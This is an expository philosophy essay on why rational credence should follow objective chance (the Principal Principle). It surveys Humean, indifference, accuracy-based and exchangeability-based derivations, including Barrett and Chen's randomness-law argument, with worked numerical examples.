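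In a simple case, a particle that starts in the top half of its initial region gives the result "up" when someone measures its spin, and one that starts in the bottom half gives "down". If a random sequence determines which half each particle starts in, the results repeat that sequence. The general theory requires an endless series of measurements, but the number of particles can be finite. The positions of any number of particles correspond to a single point in a space with three dimensions for each particle, and this point can be random because its coordinates have infinitely many digits.

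Barrett and colleagues prove that any computable series of measurements then gives a random sequence of results. If the measurements are independent repetitions of the same experiment, the frequencies are certain to approach the values that quantum mechanics predicts. The series must be computable because someone who knew all the positions could choose each measurement's direction so that every result was "up". No program could calculate those directions without access to the exact positions.

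The proof also assumes that the initial quantum state is computable. In *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics*, Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild leave open the question of when the particles in one part of the universe remain random relative to the probabilities for that part.

Extreme finite runs remain possible in this theory too. If "up" and "down" are equally probable and the measurements are independent, the initial arrangements that lead to twenty "up" results in a row have a total probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The non-random arrangements have a total probability of zero, so some of the arrangements that lead to this run must be random, and the law permits them.

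## Why belief should follow chance

A law that permits twenty heads in a row does not settle how confident anyone should be that they will occur. Suppose Ben knows that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, but has a credence of 70% in heads on each toss. His credence in twenty heads is then about 1 in 1,250, although the chance is about 1 in a million. His credences violate the Principal Principle but obey every axiom of probability, so rejecting the principle is coherent, as Barrett and Chen point out in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025). According to *What is Probability?*, we are sure that the principle is true but "at a loss to say why".

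### The threat of circularity

The obvious reply to Ben, that he will lose money, risks circularity. He thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. If he buys one ticket for each of 1,000 tosses, he will probably lose about $200. "Probably" means that the loss has a high chance. Ben can agree that his chance of breaking even is less than 1 in 10³⁶ and still ask why he should not expect to break even. If we answer that people should have little confidence in things with a low chance, we are assuming the Principal Principle in order to defend it.

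Hoefer shows that hypothetical frequentists face a regress when they try to explain why belief should follow chance. The limiting frequency in endless tossing implies nothing about the next 1,000 tosses, so they can only say that following the chances has a high chance of success. To explain why this second chance should matter, they need a third, and so on.

We might point instead to past success, since casinos have long made money by relying on chances. But statisticians normally use the principle when they estimate a chance from a record of results, so Hoefer thinks it would be circular to support the principle with the success of their estimates. He makes an exception for chances that physicists derive from theory. Even with those chances, we would have to assume that what worked in the past will keep working.

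*Objective Probability as a Guide to the World* (Strevens 1999) concluded that nobody can justify the principle on any account of chance. Strevens's encyclopedia entry *Probability and Chance* (2005) describes a strong parallel between this problem and the problem of induction, which is to explain why we may expect the future to resemble the past. David Hume argued that we can't justify this expectation by saying that it has always been right, because that assumes what we are trying to show.

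In 1993, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argued that if Ben equates chance with limiting frequency and believes that the chance of heads is 1/2, any credence other than 1/2 in heads on the next toss is incoherent. Strevens replied that their argument tacitly uses a principle of indifference. Hoefer thinks Strevens misreads the argument.

### Deriving the principle from frequencies

Humeans have a possible way out of the circle, because on their view the chances depend on what actually happens. Hoefer's derivation concerns a common type of event, such as the toss of a fair coin:

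1. If the chance of heads is x, the frequency of heads across history is close to x, and the results look random and stable over time. Otherwise the best system would give heads a different chance, or none.
2. In most moderately long series of tosses, the frequency is therefore near x, sometimes above it and sometimes below.
3. Someone who has to guess these frequencies will therefore do better most of the time by guessing x than by always guessing some clearly different number.
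4. Having a credence of x throughout a series just is having a credence of x in each toss. If the first is reasonable, the second must be too.

For example, suppose history contains many series of 100 fair tosses, with the usual variation in the number of heads. A guess of 50% heads is closer to the actual share than a guess of 60% in about 82% of the series. The guess of 60% is closer in about 14%, and the two guesses tie in the rest.

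"Most" refers to a share of actual series rather than a chance, so the argument is not circular. Strevens had also proved that following the chances is a winning strategy when the frequencies are close to them, but he objected that nothing guarantees this closeness. Hoefer answers that a Humean account of chance does guarantee it.

But Ben wants to know about the *next* 100 tosses, which may be among the exceptions. To apply the argument, he has to assume that they are like the majority. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* relies on such a rule, called direct inference. Under this rule, if you know only that 80% of As are Bs, you should be 80% confident that the next A is a B. The rule is hard to doubt, but it is a rule of rationality and does not follow from facts about frequencies.

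The derivation is also weaker for rare events. Hoefer imagines a roulette wheel with 43 slots that is only ever spun 800 times. One number comes up 32 times, or once in 25 spins, although its chance is 1/43. Hoefer admits that a credence of 1/43 might not do better than 1/25 in most short series of spins, and that 1/25 is certain to do better over all 800.

Long runs are an extreme case of this problem. Probably no fair coin will ever land heads 100 times in a row, so the frequency of such runs is probably zero. If so, a credence of zero would be slightly closer to the frequency than a credence equal to the chance, which is 8 in 10³¹ for any given 100 tosses. To reach the right credence, Ben has to multiply his credences for single tosses, including his credence in another head after 99 in a row. History probably contains no runs of 99 heads either, so a Humean has to rely on patterns in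 more ordinary tosses.

### Deriving the principle from indifference

In *Proving the Principal Principle*, Schwarz (2014) also starts from a Humean account but adds a principle of indifference. To see why this helps, suppose a world has only four tosses, the chance of heads is just its frequency, and Ben knows that it is 3/4. The possible sequences are HHHT, HHTH, HTHH and THHH. If he finds them equally credible, his credence in heads on any particular toss is 3/4, because three of the four sequences have heads there.

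The full principle does not follow from frequencies in this way. Schwarz's earlier blog post *From Chance to Credence* describes someone who knows that 70% of tosses so far landed heads, but that about 50% of all tosses, past and future, land heads. She should expect more tails than heads from now on, but under the Principal Principle she should ignore the record of past tosses.

Schwarz therefore suggests another route, through Bayes's theorem. By the Principal Principle, an event should raise our credence in theories that gave it a higher chance than we expected. This makes sense on Lewis's account, because a theory is better, in part, for giving high chances to what happens. It would be harder to explain if chances were independent of events. Schwarz concludes that Lewis's account implies something close to the principle. His argument seems a good explanation of why the evidence favours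 one theory over another, but it is less clear that it determines exactly how much.

Indifference is a reasonable premise when there are four sequences, but Barrett and Chen doubt that it works for infinite histories. There are many ways to spread credence over infinitely many possibilities, and choosing one as "uniform" may already depend on the chances. For endless tossing, the usual choice treats every toss as independent with a probability of 1/2, just as a theory of a fair coin does. We also can't get indifference from Hawthorne and colleagues' argument that the Principal Principle implies it, because that argument starts from the principle we are trying to prove.

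### The argument from accuracy

Richard Pettigrew defended the principle in an article in 2012 and a book in 2016 by arguing that credences should be accurate. If we again measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth (1 or 0), a toss with a 1/2 chance of heads gives the following results:

| Credence in heads | Inaccuracy if heads | Inaccuracy if tails | Average, weighted by chance |
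|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Ben's credence of 0.7 in heads is more accurate than 0.5 if the coin lands heads, so it is not worse in every case. Steeger (2018), in *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, describes a common test of coherence that rejects a set of estimates only if some other set is sure to be more accurate. This test rules out credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.6 in tails but allows Ben's 0.7 and 0.3.

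To rule those out, the argument uses the chances to weight the possible results. If the chance of heads is p, the average inaccuracy of a credence c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

A credence c has the lowest average inaccuracy when it equals the chance p. If Ben is unsure of the chance, he can still reject a credence if some other credence has a lower average inaccuracy under every chance he considers possible. For example, if the chance must be 0.4 or 0.6, a credence of 0.9 has a higher average inaccuracy than a credence of 0.6 in both cases.

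The argument depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we used the plain distance instead of its square, the best credence in an outcome with a 60% chance would be 100%. Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to prefer the squared distance or a similar measure.

A more serious objection concerns the weighting. According to Barrett and Chen, Fabrizio Cariani (2017) and Matthew Kotzen (2018) have criticized Pettigrew for relying on norms that may already presuppose deference to chance. If Ben uses his own credences as weights, a credence of 0.7 has an average inaccuracy of 0.21 and a credence of 0.5 has an average inaccuracy of 0.25, so he will change his mind only if he already thinks the chances are better weights. That is what the argument was supposed to show. Khawaja's similar argument for primitive chances faces the same objection.

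Humeans can use the frequency instead of weighting by chance. If 503 of 1,000 tosses land heads, a constant credence of 0.7 has an average inaccuracy of about 0.289, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. But like Hoefer's derivation, this comparison is about the whole series, so Ben needs a further reason to apply it to his next toss.

### Credences that ignore order

Barrett and Chen's October 2025 derivation combines exchangeable credences, which ignore the order of the results, with their randomness law for endless coin tossing, which requires heads and tails to be equally frequent in the long run. The derivation does not require a Humean account of chance.

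According to de Finetti's theorem, if someone's credences about an endless series are exchangeable, her credence in any particular sequence of n tosses with s heads is

∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ μ(dθ), taken over all θ from 0 to 1.

Here θ is a possible limiting frequency of heads, and μ describes how she divides her credence among the possible values of θ. For each value, the formula takes the probability the sequence would have if the tosses were independent with a chance θ of heads, and then averages these probabilities. The theorem also implies that only one μ fits her credences, and that she must be certain the frequency has a limit.

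Suppose she divides her credence equally between limiting frequencies of 1/4 and 3/4. Her credence in two heads is (1/2 × 1/16) + (1/2 × 9/16), or 5/16. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 1/2, so if it lands heads, her credence in another head rises to 5/8.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose she knows that N tosses will include K heads. Because she treats every order alike, predicting the first few results is like drawing tickets without replacement from a box of N, K of them marked heads. If N is huge, removing a few tickets hardly changes the proportions, so the draws are almost independent, each with probability K/N of heads. As N grows without limit, the dependence vanishes and K/N becomes the limiting frequency. If she does not know K, she averages over its possible values.

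The derivation of the Principal Principle is then short:

1. Given the law, Ben's credences about the tosses are exchangeable.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, they are an average over possible limiting frequencies.
3. The law logically implies that the limiting frequency is 1/2. Given the law, he must therefore be certain of this, and all the weight in the average goes to θ = 1/2.
4. His credence in any particular sequence of n tosses is therefore (1/2)ⁿ.

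His credence in heads on each toss is therefore 1/2, and the results of other tosses do not change it. His credence in twenty heads is 1 in 1,048,576, and he gives no finite run a credence of zero.

The argument would be circular with an ordinary law that gives each toss an independent 1/2 chance of heads. Such a law allows limiting frequencies other than 1/2 but gives them a chance of zero. To dismiss them, Ben would have to move from a chance of zero to a credence of zero, which already uses the Principal Principle. The constraining law forbids those frequencies, so Ben can rule them out by logic alone.

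The proof uses only the law's constraint on frequency. Barrett and Chen include randomness in the law partly because it makes every finite series of results possible, which allows Ben's credences to be exchangeable. A law that forbade some finite sequences but not their rearrangements would force Ben to assign different credences to the same results in different orders.

### Finite histories

This problem arises when Barrett and Chen adapt the argument to a history of W tosses. Their finite law requires the frequency of heads to be within a small margin ε of 1/2, and forbids sequences that a program could compress by more than a certain amount. The law excludes HTHT… but permits most rearrangements of it, so if Ben's credences were exchangeable before he accepted the law, they no longer are afterward.

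They solve this by averaging his credences over all possible orders, which changes them very little. They then show that his credence in any particular results for k tosses differs from (1/2)ᵏ by at most

kε + 4k/W + a tiny correction for the forbidden sequences.

The term kε allows for the margin in the frequency, and the term 4k/W allows for the difference between drawing tickets with and without replacement. In their example, W is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) and k is 1,024, so the total error is at most about 1 in 100 billion. For a fixed k, the error approaches zero as W grows.

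This is accurate enough for a single toss but not for a long run. The chance of 1,024 heads in a row is about 6 in 10³⁰⁹, far smaller than the permitted error, so Ben could give the run zero credence and still satisfy the bound. In this example, the bound guarantees a positive credence only for runs of up to about 40 heads. A more direct calculation shows that if the frequency is within ε of 1/2, drawing from the box of tickets gives 1,024 heads a probability that differs from the chance by less than a billionth of that chance.

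### Does ignoring order assume too much?

Exchangeability can seem unreasonable. If a coin has alternated between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses, most people would expect the pattern to continue. Someone with exchangeable credences about an endless series ignores the order and considers only that 500 tosses landed heads, so unless she started with unusual opinions, she will still be about 50% confident that the next toss will land heads. Schwarz likewise doubts that rational credences should have the symmetry that de Finetti's view seems to require.

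Barrett and Chen can answer this example, because they require exchangeability only *given* their law. Ben can also take seriously laws on which each result depends on the one before, and the alternating tosses would raise his credence in those laws. For such laws, Barrett and Chen use a weaker symmetry, which gives two sequences the same credence if they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of transition. For example, HHTH and HTHH both start with heads and have one transition from heads to heads, one from heads to tails and one from tails to heads. Similar reasoning then leads to the credences that match such a law.

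The law permits the coin to land heads a million times before the frequency of heads approaches its limit, and does not imply that this is unlikely. Ben could accept the law and still be 70% confident of heads on each of the next twenty tosses, as long as his credences about later tosses were different. Only exchangeability rules this out. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable credences treat the tosses as if they were independent and had the same chance of heads, so the law is needed only to fix the value of that chance.

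*Probability and Chance* reports a related criticism of de Finetti, that people have exchangeable credences about coin tosses only because they believe the tosses have independent and equal chances. If that belief is also their justification for ignoring the order of the tosses, exchangeability cannot explain why belief should follow chance.

Barrett and Chen reply that exchangeability expresses ordinary inductive reasoning. Scientists assume that Monday's electrons behave like Friday's unless they have evidence otherwise, and nobody can justify induction without circularity. This seems a fair defence, though assuming that the same laws hold every day is weaker than assuming that the order of results doesn't matter. If the defence succeeds, the Principal Principle is about as secure as induction, which fits the parallel Strevens drew.

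### Is the principle part of what "chance" means?

The principle may need no proof. Hall suggested in 2004 that someone who believes in primitive chance could treat it as a basic conceptual truth that knowledge of chance constrains rational credence. On this view, someone who asks why belief should follow chance has not fully understood the word "chance", just as someone who asks why bachelors are unmarried has not understood "bachelor". Even if this view is correct, we would still have to discover whether the world contains any chances.

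Hoefer objects that "assertion is not argument". We could define a "good tip" as one that a bettor ought to follow, but that would not show that any particular tip is good. Similarly, if the principle is part of the definition of chance, we still need a reason to think that a radium atom's tendency to decay fits the definition. Brown and Ben Porath note that the view is far from universally accepted, and quote the objection that defining objective probability as whatever makes the principle rational does not justify the principle. They report that David Wallace thinks only the many-worlds theory offers a real justification.

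Steeger proposes a less demanding definition, on which a chance is at least our best estimate of a frequency in repeated observations. If we know that the chance of heads is 1/2, we should estimate that about half of 100 tosses will land heads, and expect the number of heads to be within two or three standard deviations of 50. Two standard deviations gives a range of 40 to 60. Steeger does not think defenders of this definition have to explain why the estimate is best.

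An estimate of 50 heads does not imply any particular credence in 100 heads. To get one, Steeger supposes that we also set our credences by the standard formula for the chances of different frequencies. This supposition implies a simple version of the Principal Principle, but a sceptic could ask why our credences should follow that formula.

Elliott (2016), in *Explaining (One Aspect of) the Principal Principle without (Much) Metaphysics*, bases the explanation on people's reasons for believing in chances, rather than on what chances are. Elliott argues that a central aspect of the principle holds because of the role chances play in explanations for rational people who believe in them. For example, Ben might believe that a coin has a 1/2 chance of heads because this would explain why about half of its tosses land heads. It would then be odd for him to expect 70% heads from the same coin under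 the same conditions.

This approach is attractive because Humeans and believers in primitive chance both use chances to explain frequencies. But a chance of 1/2 can explain a record of 503 heads in 1,000 only if we already think a fair coin would be likely to produce such a record. Someone who did not connect chance with expectation could ask why this is a good explanation.
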